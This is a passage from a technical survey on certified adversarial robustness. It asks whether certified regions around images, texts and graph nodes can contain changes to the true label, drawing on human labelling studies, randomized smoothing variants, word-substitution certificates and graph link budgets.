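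In the two-number model, suppose the cleaning removes every example in which x₂ disagrees with the label. Any two examples from different classes then differ by 2 in x₂, so the dataset is r-separated with r = 1. The theorem guarantees that some classifier is perfect under all changes smaller than 1, and the classifier that uses only x₂ meets this standard. But the true label can change when x₁ changes by more than 1/2. Yang and colleagues reject an earlier theoretical trade-off because its classes overlap, but that objection does not apply here.

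When a researcher altered MNIST digits by hand within a radius of 0.3, people gave about a quarter of them a new label, even though the MNIST training images are r-separated with r = 0.37. Separation between training images therefore does not guarantee that the true label stays the same within r of each image. This result does not show that labels change at 0.1, the radius Yang and colleagues use for MNIST.

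Mangal and colleagues explicitly make two assumptions in their guarantee about accuracy under attack. Images with different labels must be at least 2ε apart, and each image's true label must stay the same everywhere within ε of it. They describe the second assumption as feasible because of the first. Separation does mean that some way of labelling all possible images would satisfy both assumptions, but the way people label them might not.

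Yang and colleagues note that the theorem applies to whole distributions, while they measured only samples, and they warn that curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security. They still expect high accuracy and robustness on the test sets, because images from different classes that lie close together are too rare to appear there. That expectation is reasonable for a benchmark, but an attacker can construct a rare image deliberately.

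Later work sometimes drops these qualifications. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) takes the result to mean that real-world objects of different classes are always some minimum distance apart. It also gives r as three to seven times the usual attack size, but that ratio describes 2r, the full distance between classes.

Even in sampled data, classes are not always separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets, and five contained examples with almost identical features but different labels. To separate the classes, the researchers had to remove between 3% and 32% of the examples in those five.

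Accuracy on a separated dataset therefore need not conflict with robustness as benchmarks measure it. The dilemma described by Tramèr and colleagues remains, because it concerns whether a classifier's labels match people's on images outside the dataset.

### Noise that varies from image to image

If ε*(x) differs between images, the certified region could vary too. Certified radii already vary, but they depend on the classifier's behaviour, not on the true labels. In randomized smoothing they also depend on the noise level σ, which is normally the same for every image. A high σ allows larger radii but blurs the boundaries between classes and lowers accuracy. It also shrinks compact class regions and expands others, so some classes lose more accuracy than others.

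Input-dependent smoothing replaces the single noise level σ with a function σ(x), which adds little noise near the decision boundary and more noise far from it. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows that earlier versions of this method issued certificates without a valid proof. The standard formula, R = σΦ⁻¹(p), assumes that the classifier uses the same noise level at the original image and the attacked one. If σ depends on the image, an attacker who changes the image also changes the noise level.

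Even a small difference in noise level matters because images have so many values. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 27.7, which varies by only about 0.35 from sample to sample. If σ is 5% lower, the typical length is 26.3. A base classifier could therefore distinguish the two noise levels by length alone and return "cat" for one and "dog" for the other. A certificate based only on vote shares has to allow for such a classifier.

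Súkeník and colleagues calculate the lowest ratio of noise at the attacked image to noise at the original at which certification is still possible.

| Winning class's share of votes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 99% | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 99.9% | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |

With a constant noise level σ of 0.5, a vote share of 99.9% certifies a CIFAR-10 image to a radius of about 1.5. If σ varies, certifying even a radius of 1 requires that σ fall by less than 4.7% anywhere within that distance. The true limit is stricter because these figures do not account for how the attacker moves the image. On ImageNet, σ can fall by at most 0.6%.

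Súkeník and colleagues obtain valid certificates by limiting how fast the noise level σ(x) can change and then checking the worst noise level possible at each distance. In an artificial two-dimensional example, varying the noise clearly improved both accuracy and certified radii. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report that varying the noise eases some problems of ordinary smoothing but needs further improvement. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes the result as showing no notable gain in certified accuracy.

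### Regions that vary by direction

A certified ball can extend no further than the nearest point at which the classifier changes its answer, even if that point lies in an unusual direction and the answer is stable in all the others. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, replace the ball with an ellipsoid, which can be longer in some directions than in others. They smooth with a separate noise level σᵢ for each pixel value. If the winning class has a share p of the votes, the certificate covers every change δ with

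√(Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p).

For a two-pixel image with noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5 and a vote share of 90%, the first pixel can change by up to 0.32 on its own and the second by up to 0.64. An ordinary certificate with σ = 0.25 and the same vote share would allow either pixel to change by only up to 0.32 on its own.

ANCER adjusts the noise levels for each test image to maximize the volume of the certified region. Eiras and colleagues count an ellipsoid as better than a ball only if it contains the whole ball, so extra length in one direction can't make up for a loss in another. They report larger regions than all earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and higher certified accuracy than other methods that adapt to each input.

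They admit that this has serious drawbacks. The method has to optimise the noise separately for each image and remember the regions it has already certified, so that a later certificate does not contradict an earlier one. As a result, the classifier's answers can depend on the order in which images arrive. The approach of Súkeník and colleagues avoids this dependence.

A certified region whose width varies by direction could in principle ease the dilemma. For a handwritten 1, the region could be narrow at the pixels where the bar of a 7 would go and wide elsewhere. But ANCER chooses which directions to widen based on where the classifier's answer is stable, with no information about where people's labels change. For the classifier that uses only x₂, ANCER could add any amount of noise to x₁ without changing any votes. Maximising the region's volume would therefore stretch it along x₁, the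 one direction in which the true label changes.

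## Whether the ball changes labels in natural images

On MNIST, a certified ball can be large enough to contain both a one and a seven. Certified balls for colour photographs are far smaller, so it is less clear that one could contain images of two classes. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the same trade-off affects photographs but is not yet apparent because nobody can train networks on such images to resist more than negligible changes.

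### Replacing the object in a photograph

Tramèr and colleagues' main example is a pair of edited ImageNet photographs. In one, a pineapple replaces a goldfinch, a change with an L2 size of 19. In the other, a strawberry replaces a hermit crab, with an L2 size of 22. Random noise of the same size, spread over the whole photograph, is imperceptible. A classifier that kept its answer under every change of size 19 would be unaffected by the noise, but it would also label the pineapple a goldfinch. They report no test in which people labelled the edited photographs, though few people would mistake a pineapple for a goldfinch.

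The size of such an edit depends on how much of the picture the object fills. If the replacement changes each colour value by about 0.3, an edit covering n pixels has an L2 size of

0.3 × √(3n).

For a size of 19, n is about 1,340 pixels, roughly a 37 by 37 square, which is less than 3% of a 224 by 224 photograph. Any dataset with small objects will therefore contain photographs in which a fairly small L2 change can hide or replace the object.

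For an edit of size 1, n is about four pixels, too few to show a goldfinch or a pineapple. Certified radii on ImageNet are close to 1, so the edits are about 20 times too large for the ball. A classifier could certify both the goldfinch and the pineapple, each at a radius of up to 9.5, without contradiction. The example is a good argument against an ImageNet certificate with a radius of 19, but randomized smoothing would need a noise level σ of at least 5 to produce one.

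Pasting in a pineapple is a crude way to change a label. The sizes 19 and 22 are only upper limits on ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that alters the label of each photograph. A proper search might find much smaller changes.

### Small changes that affect what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used PGD to find changes that made a ResNet-50 misclassify a photograph, then tested whether the same changes affected people. The 119 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw each 224 by 224 pixel photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or bird.

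Changes designed to fool a standard network had almost no effect on people, even at an L2 size of 30. When the network had instead been adversarially trained against L2 changes of size 3, about 90% of people's answers at size 30 no longer named the original category. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

An attacker can fool a standard network with noise that means nothing to people. Adversarial training probably makes the network a better guide because it teaches the network to ignore such noise. The network then changes its answer only when the attack alters features it still uses, and these overlap with the features people use. The size of the perturbation alone does not explain the effect, since neither random noise of size 30 nor blending in part of a photograph from the target category changes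 people's answers.

A change of size 30 is still far outside any ImageNet certificate. Spread evenly, it shifts every colour value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps, while a change of size 1 shifts it by about two thirds of a step. Gaziv and colleagues also looked for the smallest change at which more than 10% of answers named the target category. With their best network, this happened at a size of 9. (The exact figure needs some caution, because they describe a search between 0 and 30 but list values of 47 and 196 for weaker methods.)

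At sizes below 9, even the best network moved fewer than 10% of answers to the chosen category. A 10% shift would be much weaker evidence of a new true label than the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required for digits.

The brief display probably does not explain the results, since viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. But people with unlimited time might recover the original category more often. However, the search may have missed smaller changes that work. People typically needed changes about twice as large as the network did for the same effect, which suggests the network is an imperfect guide to human vision. Gaziv and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds.

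These results also matter for spoofed certificates. GhostCert attacks smoothed classifiers, which already resist some noise, by adding perturbations of L2 norm 2 to 10 to ImageNet photographs. The largest of these might begin to affect what people see, and then the classifier's new label would not always be clearly wrong.

### People and attacked CIFAR-10 images

CIFAR-10 is a closer comparison, because researchers have certified networks on it against L-infinity changes of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite the earliest evidence, a result by Sharif and colleagues (2018) that changes about three times as large (25/255) can reliably fool people labeling the images.

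That size is just below 27/255, the radius in the theorem by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues. So, as on MNIST, the separation between training images does not guarantee that labels stay the same within that radius.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how people label images perturbed by up to 8/255. They adversarially trained a large network and attacked all 10,000 test images with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The network misclassified 2,629 of the attacked images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, then labelled those images and rated their confidence as high or low.

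On average, the three people labelled about 64% of these images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. If people also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately fitted curves to the performance of many networks of different sizes, and predicted from them that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. The match is suggestive, but it could be a coincidence, because the human figure comes from images designed to fool one network.

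An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, or about 280 images, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network. The rest did not clearly show any class.

The 280 images matter most for certificates because they could be invariance-based adversarial examples for a certified network. The ambiguous images could not be such examples, since people see no new class in them.

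If all 280 are real label changes, a classifier that always matched human labels could be certified at 8/255 on at most about 97% of the test images. Zhang and colleagues certified about 33%, so this limit does not yet restrict certified networks. For digits at a radius of 0.4, however, the benchmark scores had already passed the limit implied by the handmade examples.

The figure of 280 could be too high or too low. The same people mislabelled more than a tenth of the unmodified versions, so some of the labels may have been in doubt before the attack. There were also few raters, and all the human ones belonged to the research team. The figure could be too low because AutoAttack searches for changes that fool the network, not for changes that alter people's labels. A search for the second kind could find label changes in other images, including the 7,371 that the network classified correctly.

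Testing the unmodified images matters because people can agree with a network's new answer even if the attack has made no visible change. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), crowd workers agreed with 22% of the networks' predictions on attacked ImageNet photographs. The study suggests that the predicted object was often already visible in the picture. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so an attack can shift a network's answer from one object in the scene to another without changing what the photograph shows.

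*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) also gives some informal evidence at 8/255. Fort reports showing a lecture audience two attacked images and asking them to pick from a limited set of classes. The audience mostly labeled a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, as the network had. Fort gives no counts, and two chosen images cannot show how common the effect is.

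Fort also has a stake in the result, because he was defending his own method against a published attack. If some successful attacks change what people see, his defence looks better than its benchmark score suggests. He found that a programming error had let the published attack exceed its limit of 8/255, sometimes reaching 160/255, and its researchers acknowledged the mistake. That correction is well documented, but the lecture is still not a controlled test.

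People may notice changes that are far too small to make them relabel an image. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. They almost always missed L-infinity changes of 1/255 but detected changes of 8/255 more than 80% of the time. Like the ratings that Fazlija and colleagues collected, these rates don't measure whether people would assign the image to a different class.

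No single pixel distance marks even the point where people first notice a change between two images. None of the pixel norms tested in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) matched people's judgements of that point. The L3 norm came closest, but the results still varied considerably.

### Robust networks and people outside the ball

A network's robustness inside small balls could still be a sign that it divides images into classes much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images that need not lie near any photograph. Their four ImageNet networks were adversarially trained against L-infinity changes of 4/255, but none had a certificate.

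1. Choose two of the four networks and two classes, such as lion and race car.
2. Use an image generator to search for a picture that one network confidently labels a lion and the other a race car.
3. Repeat this for every pair of networks and for 56 ordered pairs of classes, and keep three pictures for each combination, or 1,008 in total.
4. Ask ten people to choose between the two classes for each picture.

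Sixty people each judged 168 pictures. The table shows how often each network agreed with individual participants on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network.

| Network | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

The majority answer of the other participants matched an individual's answer 85.0–86.8% of the time. The two networks give opposite answers for every picture, so exactly one of them matches whichever answer a person chooses. Their average agreement with people must therefore be 50%, as it is for the four percentages in the table, and this average is not evidence that the networks do no better than chance.

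Reznik and colleagues reply that the design did not force each network to score near 50%. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5–87.9%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. The results therefore show that none of the four was much closer to people than its rivals, but not that all four generally do no better than chance. On pictures designed for pairs of other networks, the four agreed with people 64.6–72.0% of the time.

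A better test uses 17 other adversarially trained networks that played no part in making or selecting the pictures, so the design does not fix their average agreement with participants. On average, these networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). The best of the 17 networks reached 73.2%.

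This is good evidence that robust networks and people classify such pictures differently. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary photographs, because Reznik and colleagues selected pictures on which robust networks disagree. Among the 17 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree significantly better with people, though a modest relationship could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

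The study cannot show whether true labels change inside a certified ball, because its pictures are not small alterations of labelled photographs. It is relevant to certificates less directly, because robustness within a small distance of each photograph, even when proven, leaves the network's answers elsewhere largely undetermined.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) also looked outside the ball. They searched for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image while barely changing a network's response for one class, then asked 25 people to classify these images. For an adversarially trained network, the images became much harder to recognise when the search maximised differences in the network's deep layers instead of in the pixels. For a standard network, they became easier to recognise.

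Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, changed CIFAR-10 images by an L2 distance of about 16 while keeping the network's answer the same. The network remained almost fully confident, but a separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of the images. Borji used the second network as a stand-in for people and supported this choice with a pilot test of five participants. Neither adversarial training nor the other standard defences he tried reduced the attack's success.

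These images become coloured noise instead of showing a new class, so they are not invariance-based adversarial examples. The distance of 16 is also nearly 40 times the largest radius in the LipNeXt results for CIFAR-10.

### Where label changes and certificates overlap

The table gives the smallest changes for which these studies provide evidence that some people give the image a different label.

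| Images and norm | Smallest change | Evidence from people | Radius of current certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | About 280 of 10,000 images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 8/255, for about a third of images |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | About 1.7 | The same images | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 8/255 | Two images, informally (Fort) | – |
| ImageNet, L2 | 9 | One answer in ten (Gaziv and colleagues) | About 1 |
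| CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, L2 | None measured | – | 0.14 to 0.42 |

CIFAR-10 with L-infinity changes of 8/255 is the only row in which the sizes overlap, but the images may differ. The raters examined images on which a strong adversarially trained network had changed its answer. The images that a certified network can certify are probably mostly far from its class boundaries, where such attacks tend to fail, so perhaps few of the 280 label changes lie inside a certified ball.

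To test directly whether labels change inside certified balls, researchers could take images that a network has certified at 8/255, use a separate robust network to search each ball for a change of class, and ask independent participants to label the results. None of these studies did this, so the evidence shows that label changes exist at a certified radius, but not inside the certified balls themselves.

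Certified L2 radii are clearly smaller than the changes that studies found to affect labels. A change of size 9 on ImageNet, spread evenly over the image, shifts each value by about 6 brightness steps, close to the 8 steps used on CIFAR-10. The certificates cover at most about 0.7 of a step on ImageNet and 2 steps on CIFAR-10. On this rough comparison, certified radii would have to grow about ninefold on ImageNet and fourfold on CIFAR-10 to reach those sizes. Smaller changes could have an effect in photographs with very small objects, because an attacker can concentrate the whole change on the object.

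For some CIFAR-10 images, randomized smoothing may already come close to certifying a ball that contains changes to the true label. Ghiasi and colleagues measured an average certified radius of 0.78 with σ = 1, but a nearly unanimous vote can certify an image well beyond 1.7. A ball that large would contain every L-infinity change of 8/255, including any that changes the image's true label.

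## Text and graph certificates that include changes of meaning

A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but an attacker who edits text or a graph (a network of linked items) has to swap a whole word or add a whole link. Certificates for such inputs therefore cover a set of edits instead of a distance. A single edit can change the true label, as when replacing one word turns "The film is never dull" into "The film is always dull".

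### Lists of allowed words

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) certified classifiers against attackers who replace words with similar ones. One task is to decide whether an IMDB film review is positive or negative.

1. For each word in the review, list its eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Drop any that are too distant.
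2. Drop any neighbour that makes the surrounding text much less probable according to a language model.
3. Look up the classifier's own vectors for the word and its remaining neighbours, and find the lowest and highest value of each coordinate.
4. Pass these ranges through the network with interval bound propagation, and certify the review if the label is the same for everything in the ranges.

Suppose a word has the vector (0.2, 0.7) and its two allowed replacements have (0.3, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9). The first coordinate then ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 and the second from 0.6 to 0.9. These ranges also include points such as (0.3, 0.9) that match none of the three words, which loosens the bounds. Jia and colleagues added a layer that learns to rearrange the vectors so that the ranges fit more tightly. Without it, they could not get certified accuracy above 52.2% on their development data.

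The attacker can replace every word at once, so a typical review has about 10³¹ allowed versions. Jia and colleagues compare this to an L-infinity change. A limit on the number of changed words would be closer to L0. Their best classifier had a certified accuracy of 74.2%. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% after normal training.

Interval bounds become too loose for deep networks such as BERT, a large pretrained language model. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead uses randomized smoothing, with random synonyms in place of noise. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that this method lowers accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%, because its random replacements connect many unrelated words. The 2022 paper's own method certifies 76.5% of IMDB reviews and 90.6% of Yelp reviews.

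### Allowed distortions and excluded paraphrases

One reviewer quoted by Jia and colleagues puts a film on the "really bad Christmas movie list". The allowed replacements include "wicked" for "bad". In informal English, "wicked" can be praise, so someone who saw only the altered sentence might think the reviewer liked the film. A classifier certified on the original sentence must still call the altered one negative. The rest of this review is hostile enough that people would probably still label the whole text negative, but the same replacement might change how they label a shorter text.

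The paraphrase "list of really bad Christmas movies" means the same as the original, but the certificate does not cover it. The paraphrase adds a word and changes the word order, while the threat model allows only one-for-one word replacements. The classifier could therefore misclassify the paraphrase.

Other allowed replacements in the published examples include changing "worst" to "toughest" and "incredible" to "unthinkable". In another review, a film "shot" on a small budget becomes one "murdered" on a tiny budget.

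A further problem is that chains of similar words can connect words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues considered treating every word and its neighbours as the same word, which would have made robustness trivial. But because each neighbour has its own neighbours, this put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

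Replacements that change meaning also limit how many texts a classifier can certify. If a chain of allowed replacements leads from "a good film" to "a bad film", a classifier with a certificate at every step must give both phrases the same label. Jia and colleagues prevent an attacker from following such a chain by fixing the lists of allowed replacements for the original text and allowing only one replacement per word. But a classifier that labels the two phrases differently must still lack a certificate for at least one text in the chain.

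### What people think of the substitutions

The word lists are based on those of an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues (2018), who reported that people gave the altered texts their original labels. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) applied a stricter test to that attack and another, TextFooler. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4.

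The earlier attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28. In one of TextFooler's outputs, a "riveting" film became a "baffling" one. A grammar checker found more errors than before in 32% of the texts altered by the earlier attack and 50% of those altered by TextFooler. People asked whether a sentence was real or altered by TextFooler were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler reject any replacement that introduced a grammatical error or fell below stricter minimums for word and sentence similarity. The table shows results for BERT classifiers on three sets of reviews.

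| Reviews | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, stricter limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the fall in TextFooler's success rate came from the limit on word similarity. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, the success rate on IMDB rose back to 87.1%, so TextFooler had succeeded largely by using poor synonyms. A certificate with similarly strict synonym lists would cover fewer changes of meaning, but also fewer harmless paraphrases.

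These ratings do not measure how often true labels change inside a certified set. People can think a review's meaning has changed and still recognise it as negative. The attacks also chose words that fooled uncertified classifiers, so the altered texts are not a random sample of the allowed ones. The earlier attack could replace the same word repeatedly. Jia and colleagues do not allow this, so their substitutions may preserve meaning somewhat better.

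A later study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), also concludes that a significant portion of the texts from leading attacks would fail human quality checks. It found that people's judgements of grammar did not match the results of grammar-checking tools, which is a reason to treat the error rates above with caution.

### Antonyms and arbitrary words

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) provides more direct evidence on certified training. It tested classifiers on both synonyms and antonyms. Certified training made them more robust to synonym attacks but more vulnerable to antonym attacks, in which the meaning changes and the classifier keeps its old answer. The word lists of Jia and colleagues are designed to exclude antonyms, so a certificate based on such lists would not require this mistake. Robust training seems to reduce sensitivity beyond the changes it is meant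 to cover, as with the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered. *Balanced Adversarial Training* proposes training on both synonym and antonym examples.

Some text certificates limit how many words can change, but not which words can replace them. *RobustMask* (2025), a defence for models that rank documents, hides random words in many copies of a text. If an attacker has changed only a few words, a copy is unlikely to show all of them. A proof that relies only on how often the changed words are hidden must cover any replacement. For a sentiment classifier, a certificate that allows one changed word would then cover the change from "never dull" to "always dull".

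*CluCERT* (2025) replaces the hidden words with similar ones before it takes a majority vote, to keep the text closer to its original meaning. The result still depends on which words count as similar.

### Certificates for links

In a citation network, each node is a paper and each link is a citation. A classifier might predict a paper's subject from its words and the papers it is linked to. A graph neural network does this by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. The usual certificate for such a network covers every way of adding or removing up to a fixed number of links, so it is a direct counterpart of an L0 certificate.

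Randomized smoothing can provide these certificates. Suppose the method makes many copies of the graph, deleting each existing link with a probability of 60% and adding each missing link with a probability of 0.1%. If an attacker adds a link, it appears in 40% of the copies instead of 0.1%. In the worst case, all the winning class's votes come from copies without that link, and the share of such copies falls from 99.9% to 60%. A vote share of 90% would then fall to 54%, which is still a majority, so the answer is safe against any one added link.

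The proof does not show whether the link should have changed the answer. People cannot easily check this by looking at a graph, so in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) used artificial graphs for which they could calculate the best possible answer.

### Graphs with a known best classifier

Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Two nodes were linked with a probability of 0.63% if they were in the same class and 0.15% if they were not. An average node had about three links to its own class and fewer than one to the other, similar to Cora, a standard citation network. Each node also had 21 normally distributed features, with the means of the two classes K standard deviations apart.

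The best classifier predicts the more probable class given all this information, and Gosch and colleagues use its prediction as the true label. Each link to a node of class A multiplies the odds of A by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2, and each link to a node of class B divides them by 4.2. If the features are uninformative, a node with three links to A and one to B has odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of A. Two new links to B make the odds even, and a third makes B more probable.

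A node with 16 links to A and four to B would need 13 new links to B before its label changed. A fixed budget therefore affects nodes with few links the most, and most nodes in real graphs have few links. Informative features also make the label harder to change. On average, a node's features provide as much evidence as a third of a link when K is 1 and about three links when K is 3.

The table shows the percentage of nodes whose true label changed when Gosch and colleagues linked them to more nodes of the other class. A node's degree is its number of links.

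| Links added | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Node's degree | 75.7 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Node's degree + 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

With K = 1, a classifier that always agreed with the best classifier could be certified against three changed links at 53.2% of nodes at most. A classifier certified at more nodes would have to give some wrong answers, as with the certified digits at a radius of 0.4.

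### Robustness beyond the change of label

Gosch and colleagues also measured how much of a classifier's robustness is over-robustness. Suppose a node has four links, its true label changes at the third edit, and the classifier keeps its answer through all four edits. It should have kept its answer only through the first two, so half of the measured robustness is over-robustness.

They tested six kinds of graph neural network, with an attack budget equal to each node's degree. One attack linked each node to the most similar nodes of the other class, which changes the true label but is not very good at fooling a classifier. For a standard graph convolutional network with K = 0.5, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the robustness measured with this attack, but 11.4% with Nettack, an attack designed to fool the classifier. The result therefore depends heavily on the attack.

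Combining the network with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy.

None of these graph networks had a certificate, but Gosch and colleagues also tested a network that ignores links, which makes it provably robust to link changes under any budget. With K = 0.1, 43% of its measured robustness was over-robustness, and the same would be true of any classifier that withstood the full budget at every node. The graph networks came close to this upper limit. Practical certificates may cover only some nodes or fewer links, and the experiment did not measure how over-robust classifiers with such certificates would be.

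At least half of the nodes with a single link in Cora-ML, a real citation network, kept their predicted class through more than ten changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness at the most stable nodes, but they cannot measure it because nobody knows the best classifier for that network.

Gosch and colleagues' definition of the true label is also open to a reasonable objection. Adding a bar to a handwritten 1 can make it a 7, but adding citations does not change what a paper is about. Even in their artificial graphs, the new links change only the evidence about a node, not the class that generated it. If a fraudster adds links to disguise an account, the classifier should ignore them. The definition fits better in an example they give, where someone takes over an honest social media account and starts using it differently.

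### Budgets that depend on the node

Many studies limit only the total number of changed links. Cora has 5,278 links, so a budget of 5% allows 263 changes, and an attacker could use many of them on one node. Some researchers also require the attacker to preserve the degree distribution. Gosch and colleagues show that this does not preserve the labels. An attacker can remove one link within class A and one within class B, then reconnect the same four nodes with two links between the classes. Every node keeps its degree, but each of the four has lost a link to its own class and gained one to the other.

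*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) credits Gosch and colleagues with a local limit under which a node's degree may grow by no more than a fraction, such as one half. The node with three links to A and one to B could then gain at most two links to B, which would make the odds even but not reverse them. A node with one link could gain none. But a limit on growth alone would not stop an attacker from replacing a node's links with links to the other class.

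## Whether one guarantee can cover several kinds of change

Most of the certificates described so far cover one kind of change, such as pixel noise, rotation or a patch. An attacker can pick whichever kind works best on a particular image, or apply several in a row. A user cannot determine how well the classifier would do in either case from separate test results for each kind of change.

If a classifier has a certified accuracy of 80% against rotation and 70% against pixel noise, its certified accuracy against an attacker who can use either change (the union of the two) can be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Suppose researchers test the classifier on ten images and certify eight against rotation and seven against noise. If the two images that fail the rotation test also fail the noise test, seven images pass both. If no image fails both tests, only five pass both. If the two figures come from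 different networks, they provide no guarantee against the union, because each network may fail completely against the other change.

A classifier that resists each of two changes alone may still fail when one follows the other. The two-pixel network from the first section has the margin 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 and predicts A at the input (0.8, 0.2). Noise of up to 0.1 per pixel leaves the margin at 0.3 or more, and dimming both pixels by up to 40% leaves it at 0.22 or more. The network therefore withstands an attacker who can use either change but not both. Dimming the image by 40% gives (0.48, 0.12), and noise can then turn this into (0.38, 0.22). The margin falls to −0.18, so the network predicts B. The order also affects the margin, which can fall only to −0.02 if the noise comes first.

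A certificate can cover one change followed by another if its radius is large enough for both. In the rotation certificates of Li, Rimanic and colleagues, every rotated image lies within an L2 distance M of a copy whose certified radius is at least R. If R = 0.10 and M = 0.04, an attacker who has rotated the image can also add any noise with an L2 norm below 0.06 without changing the classifier's answer.

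### When robustness to one change costs robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that two kinds of robustness can be mutually exclusive. In their artificial dataset, as in that of Kamath and colleagues, inputs come from two equally common classes (y = 1 and y = −1) and have d weak features and one strong feature that usually equals y. In Tramèr and Boneh's dataset, each weak feature is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α.

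One attacker can change every feature by up to 2η (an L-infinity limit), and the other can make changes whose absolute sizes add up to at most 2 (an L1 limit). By the theorem, a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%. A classifier that always answers 1 reaches that bound, with 50% accuracy under each attack.

The L-infinity attacker can shift the weak features of a class 1 input to look like those of class −1. The L1 attacker can flip the strong feature of a class −1 input to look like that of class 1. Both attacks produce the same mixture, with a strong feature typical of class 1 and weak features typical of class −1. Any answer the classifier gives is therefore wrong for the inputs from one of the two classes.

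For example, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, a classifier that adds up the weak features and returns the sign of the total is right 97.7% of the time. An L1 change of 2 hardly affects the total, which averages 200, but an L-infinity change of 0.04 per feature moves it by 400 and reduces accuracy to 2.3%.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L-infinity noise and movement, where the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions and so hide it among the weak ones. The limit on accuracy approaches that of the first theorem as N grows. They caution that these distributions are much simpler than real data.

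They then trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against several attacks at once, without certificates. On MNIST, the limits were 0.3 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1. On CIFAR-10, they were 4/255 for L-infinity and about 7.8 for L1. On both datasets, other attacks shifted images by up to 3 pixels and rotated them by up to 30°.

Without a trade-off, one network could do as well against all the attacks as the weakest specialist does against its own attack. The table compares that ideal with the results of the best joint network, both in percent.

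| Dataset and attacks | Weakest specialist, own attack | Best joint network, worst attack per image |
|---|---|---|
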